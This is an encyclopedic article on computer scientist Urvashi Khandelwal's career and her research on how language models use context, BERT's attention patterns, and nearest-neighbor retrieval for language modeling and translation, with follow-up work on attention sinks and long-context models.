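# Urvashi Khandelwal: Career and Research on Language Models

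## Education, doctorate and career path

Urvashi Khandelwal is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP). She received her PhD from Stanford University in 2021 and is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. She is known mainly for work she did as a doctoral student: a 2018 study of how much of a text a language model uses, a 2019 analysis of Google's BERT model, and a 2019 method that improves a model's predictions by looking up similar passages in a stored collection of text.

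The language models in her papers read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next or missing token. The usual score for a language model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true tokens. Lower is better, and a model that always split its probability evenly among 20 candidates, one of them right, would score 20. When Khandelwal began her doctorate, the standard language model was the LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads text token by token and carries a memory forward. The Transformer later replaced it. This network design stacks layers of attention, a mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others, and is used in BERT and later language models.

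### Illinois and recommender systems

Khandelwal's CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science, with a minor in mathematics, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2011 to 2015). She spent her summers as an engineering intern at Qualcomm, on Google's Gmail and in Facebook's advertising group. Moone (2015) reports in a university news item, *Khandelwal Receives CRA Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Award*, that Khandelwal wrote to Jiawei Han, a professor of data mining, as a first-year student and had worked in his group since.

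The group studied heterogeneous information networks, which contain several types of object and several types of link. Such networks can help recommend films, for example. A typical recommender of the time looked for patterns in a table of users and the films they had watched. A network that also includes directors, actors and genres provides more information, since a user may like a film because it shares a director with an earlier favorite. Such a chain of types (user, film, director, film) is called a "meta-path". Yu, Ren and colleagues (2014), in *Personalized Entity Recommendation*, objected that most earlier studies used only a single type of relationship between users or items. Their system used many, with a different model for each group of users, and the meta-paths could also explain why a group received a given recommendation.

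That paper won the Test of Time Award at WSDM 2024, the web search and data mining conference where Yu and colleagues had first presented it. The award goes to a ten-year-old paper with lasting influence, according to Roblox (2024), Yu's current employer. UCLA's *Yizhou Sun and Quanquan Gu's Paper Wins Test of Time Award* credits the paper with the first use of these networks for recommendation and with many follow-ups in universities and industry. Roblox and UCLA were both praising their own employees, though the conference awarded the prize. Khandelwal was an undergraduate and the sixth of eight authors, so the award probably reflects more on Han's group than on her.

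In 2015, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, named Khandelwal one of four Outstanding Undergraduate Researchers, and Illinois gave her its C.W. Gear Outstanding Undergraduate Award. Moone describes her senior thesis project as a system to recommend reading to researchers who are new to a topic. It was meant to judge a paper's relevance by its phrases and its authority by its authors and venue, and to use meta-paths to keep the list varied.

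### Stanford, the internships and the collaborators

Khandelwal seems to have still thought of herself as a data miner when she entered Stanford's PhD program in 2015. She told the CRA that year that she hoped to contribute to "data mining and machine learning". In October 2016, she gave a talk on neural text summarization. Her dblp bibliography page lists nothing between her last Illinois paper in 2014 and her first language-model paper in 2018.

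Khandelwal's doctoral adviser was Dan Jurafsky, a computational linguist. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), she and her co-authors He He, Peng Qi and Jurafsky, all at Stanford, measured how an LSTM uses the text before a word.

Three research internships followed, and at least two of them led to papers. Khandelwal spent the summer and fall of 2018 at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where she began a paper on summarization with Łukasz Kaiser of Google, Jurafsky and Kevin Clark, a fellow student. At Facebook AI Research in the summer of 2019, she did the work for kNN-LM, a language model that mixes its own prediction with one made from similar stored contexts, according to a footnote in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019). Her co-authors were Jurafsky and Omer Levy, Luke Zettlemoyer and Mike Lewis of Facebook. She returned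 to Facebook in the summer of 2020, and that October a translation version of the method appeared, written with Angela Fan, Jurafsky, Zettlemoyer and Lewis. Given its date and co-authors, this paper probably grew out of the second Facebook internship, but her CV does not link the two.

Among the students, Khandelwal worked most often with Clark. Besides working with her on the summarization paper, he led two 2019 papers that she and Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor, co-wrote. *What Does BERT Look At?*, with Levy as third author, examined BERT's attention and won the best paper award at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language systems. *BAM!* presented a training method. Clark, Khandelwal, Levy, Manning and John Hewitt also published a 2020 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on the linguistic structure that networks like BERT learn.

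### Summarization and multi-task training

The summarization paper addressed a weakness in how researchers used pre-trained models. A summarizer then usually had an encoder network that read the article, a decoder network that wrote the summary, and attention weights that let the decoder use the encoder's output. Researchers could load both networks with weights from a pre-trained language model, but the attention weights between them had no counterpart in that model, so they started from random values and needed many summaries to train.

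In *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019), Khandelwal, Clark and colleagues dropped the encoder and used a single Transformer, so that every weight was pre-trained. They appended each summary to its article after a delimiter and trained the network to continue the text. The network had 12 layers and 135 million parameters, and they pre-trained it on a two-billion-word corpus based on Wikipedia.

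The summarization training set had about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with a summary of two or three sentences. Summaries were scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that a machine summary shares with the human one. With all the training data, the single network barely beat the pre-trained two-network system, an encoder and a decoder, by 17.7 to 17.0. With 1% of the data, fewer than 3,000 articles, the single network scored 13.1 and the two-network system scored 2.3. With so little training data, the two-network system made hardly any use of the article it was summarizing. Given a story about a man who mails Boston snow to warmer states, it produced a summary about a company that hopes to sell 30,000 bottles of snow.

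In the same paper, however, copying the first three sentences of every article, which requires no training, also scores 17.7. The best version of the model therefore only matched a trivial rule, and the 1% version scored well below it. Khandelwal and colleagues also checked whether their model was merely copying. They found that 27% of its ten-word sequences came directly from the article, compared with 70% for a well-known summarizer with a built-in copying mechanism. These results do not undermine the paper's main comparison, which was between one network and two. Most large language models since then have used the single-network design, which Khandelwal and colleagues took from Peter Liu and colleagues (2018). The paper remains a preprint.

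A model that learns many tasks at once often does worse than separate models that each learn one. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), by Clark, Minh-Thang Luong, Khandelwal, Manning and Quoc Le, addressed this problem with distillation. They first trained a separate BERT model, the teacher, for each task. They then trained one BERT model of the same size, the student, to match the probabilities the teachers gave to every possible answer. This helps because a full set of probabilities carries more information than the correct label alone.

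A student that only imitates may never get past its teachers, so the five added what they called teacher annealing. At each step the student's target is

λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × (teacher's prediction),

and λ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of training. Early on the student is copying, and by the end it is learning from the labels alone.

They tried this on GLUE, a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks. Separate models averaged 84.0 over eight of the tasks, ordinary multi-task training 85.5 and BAM! 86.0. Without annealing, BAM! scored 85.5, so distillation alone added nothing. More than three quarters of the two-point gain over separate models comes from one small task, RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Its score rose from 70.4 to 82.8, mostly because it was trained alongside other tasks. Training it with only MNLI, a much larger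 dataset for nearly the same task, raised the score to 83.4. Clark and his co-authors acknowledged that their gains were mostly small compared with those from pre-training. They also advised taking their leaderboard score "with a grain of salt", because it came from a single training run and results varied considerably between runs.

### Statistical power

Khandelwal was third author of *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which examined how much of the field's reported progress was noise of this sort. Much of the team came from Jurafsky's lab at Stanford. His list of members, *dan's lab*, has Dallas Card and Kyle Mahowald as postdocs and Peter Henderson as a doctoral student at the time.

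Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect, and researchers commonly treat 80% as the minimum. Suppose 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A survey of 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 will find one only about 30% of the time. The small surveys that do find one will also overestimate it, because only an unusually lopsided sample of that size reaches significance.

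Card and colleagues computed power by simulation, which involves assuming a true difference, generating thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, running the significance test on each, and counting how many results are significant in the right direction. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same questions, uses only the questions that exactly one of them got right. If one model has b of these and the other has c, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). Simulating it requires guessing the gap in accuracy and how often the models agree, and both guesses can come from past results.

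Several popular tests were too small to reliably detect typical improvements. MRPC, a GLUE task about paraphrases, has 1,725 test items, and a new model would have needed to beat the best existing one by 1.62 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points. SST-2, a sentiment task, needed a difference of 1.02 points, while the typical improvement was 0.57. The larger datasets were mostly fine. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human reference translations. Human evaluation looked worse, because the most common design at a major 2019 conference had three people rate each of 100 items, which under typical conditions could reliably detect only differences of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

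These figures depend on assumptions. The BLEU estimate is based on four English-to-German comparisons, and the GLUE estimates come from regressions on a modest number of published results. But the shortfall for MRPC is more than twofold, so only a large error would change the conclusion about that dataset. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. They also asked researchers to calculate power before running a comparison and to share their raw human ratings.

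### Two case studies of government AI

Khandelwal's project furthest from language modeling began in a Stanford policy course. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2019) thank her among the law and computer science students in a practicum called "Administering by Algorithm". The course's instructors also led *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI in federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a body that studies administrative procedure. Khandelwal's CV lists her as technical lead for two of the survey's case studies. The survey credits her as an author of the patent office chapter, with Daniel Ho and Alex Yu, but only as a contributor to the Social Security chapter, which Ho and Derin McLeod wrote.

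The Social Security Administration received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016. Some of its judges granted benefits in over 90% of cases, others in under 10%. The agency's most ambitious tool, Insight, checks draft decisions for more than 30 kinds of possible error, from a citation of a nonexistent regulation to a mismatch between a claimant's capacities and the demands of a job. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 80% of respondents found the flags accurate, but only 30% thought the tool sped up cases. The agency also reported that a program that grouped similar cases cut processing time by 12%. According to the chapter, that figure may be unreliable because participation was voluntary and keener staff may have been more likely to sign up.

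One of the chapter's recommendations, which is close to Khandelwal's own research, is that agencies fine-tune a pre-trained model such as BERT on a small set of labeled cases, because labeling legal decisions takes expensive lawyers. The patent chapter is about examiners' search for earlier inventions. They have to check all available databases, and deep learning looked promising as a way to reduce that work. An earlier search engine at the patent office is a cautionary example, because only users with a computer science background reported good experiences with it and the office gave it up.

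### The thesis

In 2020 Khandelwal won a Microsoft Research Dissertation Grant, worth up to $25,000, for her proposal "Understanding and Exploiting the Use of Linguistic Context by Neural Language Models". Microsoft Research chose ten recipients from about 230 applicants, all of them doctoral students from groups underrepresented in computing. Jurafsky supervised her thesis, and Manning and Percy Liang, another Stanford computer scientist, sat on the committee.

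Khandelwal's thesis, *Improving neural language models with black-box analysis and generalization through memorization* (2021), addresses two problems with language models. People cannot see why the models make their predictions, and the models generalize inconsistently, both on text like their training data and on text unlike it. The first half addresses the first problem with black-box analysis, which involves changing the input systematically, for instance by shuffling or deleting words, and observing how the predictions change. This reveals which features the model relies on. The second half gives the model an external memory of stored examples. For each prediction, the model retrieves the examples most similar to the current one and uses them to adjust the result.

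Khandelwal argues that the memory helps with both complaints. It improved language and translation models on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and a reader can inspect the retrieved examples to see what influenced a prediction. "Interpretable" has a fairly limited sense here, since neither half of the thesis explains what happens inside the network. The BERT study did examine a network's internals, but the abstract does not mention it. Khandelwal also says the memory requires no extra training, but it still takes up storage and must be searched for every prediction.

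### Google

In spring 2021, Khandelwal gave a talk on the generalizability and interpretability of language models at Carnegie Mellon, New York University and several companies, including Google. She joined Google that August. Her CV lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind from the start, but Google created that unit in 2023 by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, so the CV must use the later name for the earlier years. As of early 2026, her homepage and Jurafsky's alumni list both listed Google DeepMind as her current employer.

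Khandelwal's homepage describes an interest in how language and multimodal models generalize, and in systems that can adapt to new tasks and changing data. Khandelwal's papers since 2022 deal with screenshots, images and the calibration of language models (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Khandelwal co-organized a 2022 workshop on knowledge retrieval and language models at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

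Khandelwal has little on record about AI as a public issue beyond the government case studies. Her CV lists a 2017 talk, "Media Portrayals of AI", at Stanford's AI laboratory. General web and news searches under her name turn up no statement on AI risk.

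## How language models use context and attention

Khandelwal and her co-authors used black-box analysis in the 2018 study of an LSTM. In the 2019 study of BERT, they examined the model's internal attention weights instead. Both studies are now dated because today's leading models are far larger Transformers that predict the next token. But the two research questions are still open, and recent papers on each cite the studies.

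### Changing the input: the 2018 study

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a standard LSTM in the usual way, then measured how much worse its predictions became when they cut off the earlier words, shuffled them, replaced them or dropped some of them. They used the standard datasets Penn Treebank (0.9 million training tokens from the *Wall Street Journal*) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million from Wikipedia), and averaged each result over three trained models.

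Khandelwal and her coauthors measured how much earlier text an LSTM language model uses by giving it only the most recent tokens and finding how many it needed for perplexity to come within about 1% of its value with the full text. It needed 150 tokens on Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. Changing the model's size changed its perplexity but not this effective context. The amount of context used also varied widely between words. To predict a determiner such as "the", the model used only the last 10 tokens, while predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200.

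The next experiments tested the effect of word order. Shuffling a stretch of 20 tokens made predictions much worse if the stretch came right before the predicted word, but only slightly worse if it was further back. Shuffling or reversing everything beyond the 50 most recent tokens had no effect, but replacing those distant words with a random passage made predictions worse. The LSTM was therefore using distant words but not their order, which is the "fuzzy far away" of the title. Most of the useful information was in nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. On Penn Treebank, deleting all of these beyond the last five tokens raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen words raised it by 17%.

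The copying test measured whether the LSTM could repeat a specific word from earlier in the text. For words that had appeared only in the distant context, more than 50 tokens back, removing all of that context raised perplexity by 12% on Penn Treebank, but removing just the word raised it by only 2%. The model apparently predicted these words from the general topic. For words that had appeared nearby, removing the word raised perplexity by almost 9%, while removing the distant context raised it by about 3.5%.

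This helps explain why the neural cache worked. Edouard Grave, Armand Joulin and Nicolas Usunier had proposed this add-on in 2017. It stores the model's internal state at each step along with the word that came next, and gives each candidate word w the probability

P_cache(w) ∝ Σ_i 1[w_i = w] exp(θ h_i · h_t).

Here h_t is the current state, h_i is the stored state that preceded word w_i, and 1[w_i = w] equals 1 if that word was w and 0 otherwise. The constant θ controls how strongly the cache weights the closest matches. Suppose an article has mentioned Pizza Hut several times. When the model next reaches "Pizza", its state resembles the states stored before "Hut", so the cache gives "Hut" a high probability. The system then mixes the cache's probabilities with the model's own.

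Khandelwal and her co-authors found that the cache helped most with words that had appeared only in distant context, where the LSTM was weakest. Without the cache, perplexity on these words was 28% higher on Penn Treebank and 53% higher on WikiText-2, compared with 22% and 32% for words that had appeared nearby. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not appeared before, which were 36% of the words in Penn Treebank and 20% in WikiText-2. The researchers suggested letting the model ignore the cache when the cache had no clear match. Khandelwal's later kNN-LM extends the lookup from the current text to the training data.

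The main caveat, which the paper states, is that the LSTM never trained on altered text. Some of the measured loss may come from the unfamiliar input, so the losses are upper bounds. An earlier Google experiment suggests that this matters. An LSTM trained with only 13 tokens of context came within about 8% of the perplexity of one with unlimited context, while cutting the context to 13 tokens at test time raised the perplexity of Khandelwal's model by 25%. The caveat does not weaken the finding about distant word order, because the model can hardly have been using that order if even unfamiliar shuffling did no harm.

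### Reading attention: the 2019 study of BERT

The version of BERT in the 2019 study has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total. A head computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention that token i pays to token j is

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l),

and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j. A token therefore draws most on the tokens whose keys best match its query. The division, part of a function called softmax, makes each token's weights add up to 1, so a head cannot simply pay no attention to anything.

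Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT and recorded the attention weights. Some heads followed very simple rules. Four of them, for example, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. More strangely, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a token that marks the end of each segment of BERT's input and has no meaning of its own. The separator appears twice in a passage, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if heads spread their attention evenly.

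Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. In head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They supported this reading with gradients, which measure how much a small change in an attention weight would change BERT's loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. They doubted that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other separator rather than broadly across the passage.

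They also tested whether attention heads capture grammatical dependencies. In a dependency analysis, almost every word in a sentence depends on another, as a direct object depends on its verb or a determiner on its noun. For each word, they took the word to which a head gave the most attention as that head's prediction, and compared the predictions with linguists' labels. As a baseline, they always predicted the word at a fixed distance, such as two words to the left.

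| Task | Best attention head | Its score (%) | Simple baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Noun modifier to noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All dependencies | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation slightly inflates the results, but luck is very unlikely to explain the 47-point gap for direct objects. Some relations showed almost no gain, and no single head parsed well overall. Head 5-4 did fairly well at coreference, which here means linking a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. It chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching on the main word and 69% for a small rule-based system.

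Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found specialist heads in a larger BERT and in RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They then built the best complete tree they could from each head's weights. These trees were not much better than a trivial one that attaches each word to its neighbor, even though their method started from the correct root and the trivial one did not. They concluded that some heads specialize in particular syntactic relations but no single head captures a sentence's full syntax, and that reading attention weights directly may miss much of the syntactic information BERT encodes.

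Clark and colleagues had tried to get around this by combining the heads. They kept BERT fixed and trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict which word each word depends on from the attention weights of all the heads at once. With attention alone, the probe got 61% of the dependencies right. When it could also adjust each head's importance according to the two words involved, it got 77%. The same probe scored only 30% on a version of BERT that kept its trained word and position vectors but had random weights everywhere else, so the result depended on what BERT had learned in training. A small network given only the words and the distance between them was a stronger baseline, at 58%. Attention therefore added about 19 points to what could be predicted without it.

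Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, the PNAS paper that Khandelwal co-wrote, joined this work to a second line of evidence from the same Stanford group. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, had studied the vectors that BERT computes for words instead of its attention. They looked for a linear transformation B such that the squared distance between two transformed vectors,

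‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²,

matches the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's parse tree. Such a transformation exists, and it allows an approximate reconstruction of the tree.

Engineers had long trained parsers on sentences that people had labeled by hand, which reveals little about how a child might learn grammar from speech alone. Linguists had mostly dismissed language models as scientifically uninteresting. In the PNAS paper, Manning and his co-authors argued that BERT had learned major parts of sentence structure just by predicting missing words. This shows that text contains enough information to learn that structure, though not that children learn it in the same way.

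### The dispute over attention as explanation

A few months before the BERT study, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the common practice of highlighting the words with the most attention as the reasons for a prediction. They mostly tested LSTMs that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. If attention explained predictions, they argued, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to the word "waste", but they found that very different weights, favoring words such as "was", gave the same prediction.

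Later work softened this conclusion. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that attention predicts importance, but only noisily. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which summarizes the debate, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments do not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. In Jain and Wallace's results, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processed each word separately. This is probably because an LSTM's state at one word also contains information about neighboring words, so attention to a position is not quite attention to a word. BERT's upper layers have the same problem.

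Clark and colleagues answered that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a given prediction. For that aim, a head that tracks direct objects is a finding even if BERT does not always use it. This is a good defense of the grammar results, but it also limits them, because they do not show that BERT would do worse without head 8-10. The paper cites experiments in which researchers removed many heads from Transformers with little harm. The defense does not cover the no-op claim, which needed the gradients because it is about how attention affects BERT's output.

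### How newer models use distant text

Some models can now take in a million tokens, so the limits of 150 and 250 tokens are out of date, but newer models can still predict many tokens from recent text alone. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much recent text three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. They started with the last 32 tokens and added more until the model confidently predicted the right one. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough in 75–80% of cases. They counted only tokens that the model could predict confidently from the full text, which probably favors easy ones. Closely matching the model's full set of probabilities required more context.

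Their result fits the 2018 finding that different words need very different amounts of context. It also points to a weakness in perplexity as a measure of long-range ability. If most tokens depend only on the last few sentences, a model can score well on average even if it predicts the rest poorly.

Tests that require distant information have produced mixed results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, most models' effective length rarely exceeded half the advertised length, though those models are now old. In a test reported in *LooGLE v2* (2025), researchers kept the beginning and end of long documents and varied how much of the middle the model received. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 16.0 with 16,000 tokens to 24.2 with 128,000, so the model used the middle, but its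 score stayed low.

Models can also find a distant fact more easily than they can use it to change a prediction. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests this with idioms. "Spill the beans" normally means to reveal a secret, but in a story that opens in a warehouse, it may refer to actual beans. Models could often identify the distant scene when asked about it directly, yet still interpret the phrase in its usual sense. The 2018 LSTM barely used specific distant words at all, whereas newer models have the information available but can still be influenced more by nearby words.

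*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports the closest parallel to "fuzzy far away" in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Beyond the nearest few thousand tokens, these models match a token by its words and rough region, not its exact position. The boundary has moved from about 50 tokens in the LSTM to a few thousand. The LSTM ignored the order of distant words, but a Transformer stores information about a passage's word order in its keys and values while the passage is nearby, and that information remains available later.

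The paper uses this to let a model draw on text outside its normal window, by giving distant keys positions inside it. On RULER, Llama did about as well with this method as with ordinary full attention (70.8 against 69.9), but Mistral did clearly worse (67.8 against 75.5).

### Attention sinks

Heavy attention to a meaningless token is also common in models other than BERT. Researchers now call such a token an "attention sink". In models that predict the next token, it is usually the first token of the text, often a special start marker. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) cite Clark and colleagues among the first to observe the phenomenon. Barbero's team found that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model put an average of at least 80% of their attention on the first token, compared with 78% of the heads in the 405-billion-parameter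 model.

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can therefore attend to the first one, which never takes in information from any other token. This makes the first token a stable place to put spare attention.

Barbero and colleagues also found a clear example of a no-op in one head of Google's Gemma 7B. The head responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so when the head puts nearly all its weight there, it outputs almost nothing and the token's representation passes through nearly unchanged. Clark and colleagues had suspected this mechanism in BERT.

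They argue that doing nothing is useful because attention is a form of averaging, and repeating it over many layers can make the representations of different tokens too similar to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the other tokens if they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found that sinks barely formed at 128 tokens but became much more common at longer lengths, as the theory predicts.

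A sink can be essential even though it carries no meaning. In models always trained with the start marker first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This is consistent with the tiny gradients in BERT, because gradients measure the effect of small changes in attention, while removing the token forces all of that attention onto tokens that do carry content.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that a softmax transformer cannot solve a certain task without an attention sink. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero at every other position. If a model with a single attention layer puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, it must shrink their value vectors to almost nothing, and then it cannot output their average when the trigger appears. It therefore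 has to put nearly all its attention on the first token, which serves as the sink, whenever there is no trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

The proof covers an artificial task, and real models may have other ways to do nothing. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that changes to a model's design or training can suppress sinks without making the model worse at language modeling. They also found that sinks push some heads toward nearby words, which may be one way that Transformers come to favor recent text.

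It is less certain that a sink is empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process both images and text, cites recent arguments that the sink holds global information that affects what the model generates. If so, the first token in newer models may partly serve as a summary for other heads to read, an explanation that Clark and colleagues rejected for BERT's separator.

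## Adding nearest-neighbor retrieval to language models

kNN-LM works much like the neural cache, but it searches a separate collection of text, usually the model's own training data, instead of the document being read. Khandelwal and colleagues started from the idea that recognizing similar contexts may be easier than predicting the next word. Any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same next words, even without knowing what those words are. If language models have the same strength, they should predict better when they can check what followed similar contexts elsewhere.

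### How kNN-LM works

The method starts with a trained language model and leaves its weights unchanged. The model reads a text collection once. At each position it turns the preceding context c_i into a vector f(c_i), and the system stores this vector (the key) with the token w_i that came next (the value). The resulting table is the datastore:

(K, V) = {(f(c_i), w_i)}.

To predict the token after a new context x, the system computes f(x) and finds the k stored vectors closest to it, with k = 1,024 in the main experiments. A softmax over the negative distances turns these neighbors into a probability distribution:

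p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ_(k_i, v_i)∈N 1[v_i = y] exp(−d(k_i, f(x))).

Here N is the set of neighbors and d is the squared Euclidean distance. Neighbors with the same next token pool their probability, and a token that followed none of the neighbors gets zero. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x).

The weight λ is tuned on held-out text, and 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, a Wikipedia dataset with 103 million training tokens.

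In one of the paper's examples, the model has to predict the word after "a significant impact on the" in an article about a New Zealand rugby team that toured in the 1880s. The correct word is "development", and the model alone gave it a probability of 0.124. Retrieval gave it 0.998, because the datastore contained a sentence from an article about the team's captain saying that he "had a lasting impact on the development" of something. With a weight of 0.25 on retrieval and 0.75 on the model, the combined probability is about 0.34. Other neighbors also contained "impact on the", followed by "district" or "game", but they got almost no weight because the rest of their context was different.

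Khandelwal and her co-authors got the best results when the vector was the input to the feed-forward network in the Transformer's last layer, which gave a validation perplexity of 16.06, compared with 17.07 for the model's final output vector. They suggested that the feed-forward network mainly serves the prediction, while the attention before it does more to represent the context.

### Perplexity results and the memorization control

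| Test text | Model's training data | Datastore | Perplexity without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | Same as training | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | Books | Same as training | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Books | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

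The WikiText-103 result was a record at the time, and adding a neural cache lowered the perplexity further, to 15.79. The result is surprising because the datastore held only text the model had already seen in training.

In the scaling test, a model trained on all 3 billion Wikipedia tokens scored 15.17, so retrieving from the data worked better than training on it. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat that model. However, both models had only 247 million parameters, and a larger one would probably have learned more from the extra data. The test therefore shows that retrieval can make up for a small model, but it doesn't show that retrieval can replace training in general.

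In a test of domain transfer, adding a datastore of books cut a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books by 14 points, with a higher λ of 0.65. This closed more than half of the 23-point gap between that model and one trained on books. One table caption in the paper wrongly gives 23 points as the gain from retrieval.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether these gains came simply from memorizing the training text. They trained a second Transformer without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Its training loss fell to zero, so it had memorized the whole dataset, but mixing its predictions with the original model's improved validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for retrieval. Mixing in a model based on short word sequences improved it by only about 0.2. They concluded that memorizing text in a network's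 weights makes the network worse at representing which contexts are similar, while a datastore preserves this ability.

### Translation

In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2020), Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues extended the method to translation as kNN-MT. Each key represents the entire source sentence and the part of the translation written so far, and the value is the next token of the translation. They also divided each distance by a temperature T before the softmax, so each neighbor's term becomes exp(−d/T). At T = 1, the closest neighbor can take nearly all the probability, and translations were clearly worse than at T = 10 or 100, the values that worked best.

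They tested it on the single-model version of the German-to-English system that won a 2019 translation competition. Adding a datastore of about 770 million tokens from the system's own training data raised its BLEU score from 37.59 to 39.08. By Card and colleagues' estimates, a gain of 1.5 points on the test's 2,000 sentences is unlikely to be noise.

The gains were much larger on specialized text. Across five domains (medicine, law, IT, the Koran and film subtitles), the same system averaged 33.82 without retrieval. It averaged 42.63 with a separate datastore for each domain, a gain of 8.8, and 43.04 with one datastore that combined all the domains, a gain of 9.2. The paper's abstract attributes the 9.2 gain to domain-specific datastores, but the figure matches the gain from the combined datastore. Both averages with retrieval were higher than the best earlier result, 41.26, which came from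 models trained on these domains.

Retrieval could also assemble names that were not in the datastore. For example, the system split "Haysom" into "Hay" and "som", then found examples with "Hayes" and "Haydn" for the first piece and "Grissom" and "Folsom" for the second. But it had to search the datastore again for every token, which made generation about a hundred times slower when the datastore had billions of entries.

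### Why retrieval from the training data helps

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, compared a datastore to a model's ordinary output layer. That layer holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary and compares it with the current context. A datastore does the same with an average of about 5,000 vectors per word. They replaced the datastore with a second output layer of ordinary size, which used the same internal vector as kNN-LM's keys. This lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, while retrieval lowered it to about 19.1. By their estimate, 55% of the gain came from combining two representations of the context and did not require retrieval.

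They also found that approximate search, which kNN-LM uses for speed, gave better predictions than exact search (a perplexity of 19.17 against 19.74). A little imprecision may keep the system from relying too heavily on its training examples. They also repeated the memorization control with their own overfitted model, which again did not help.

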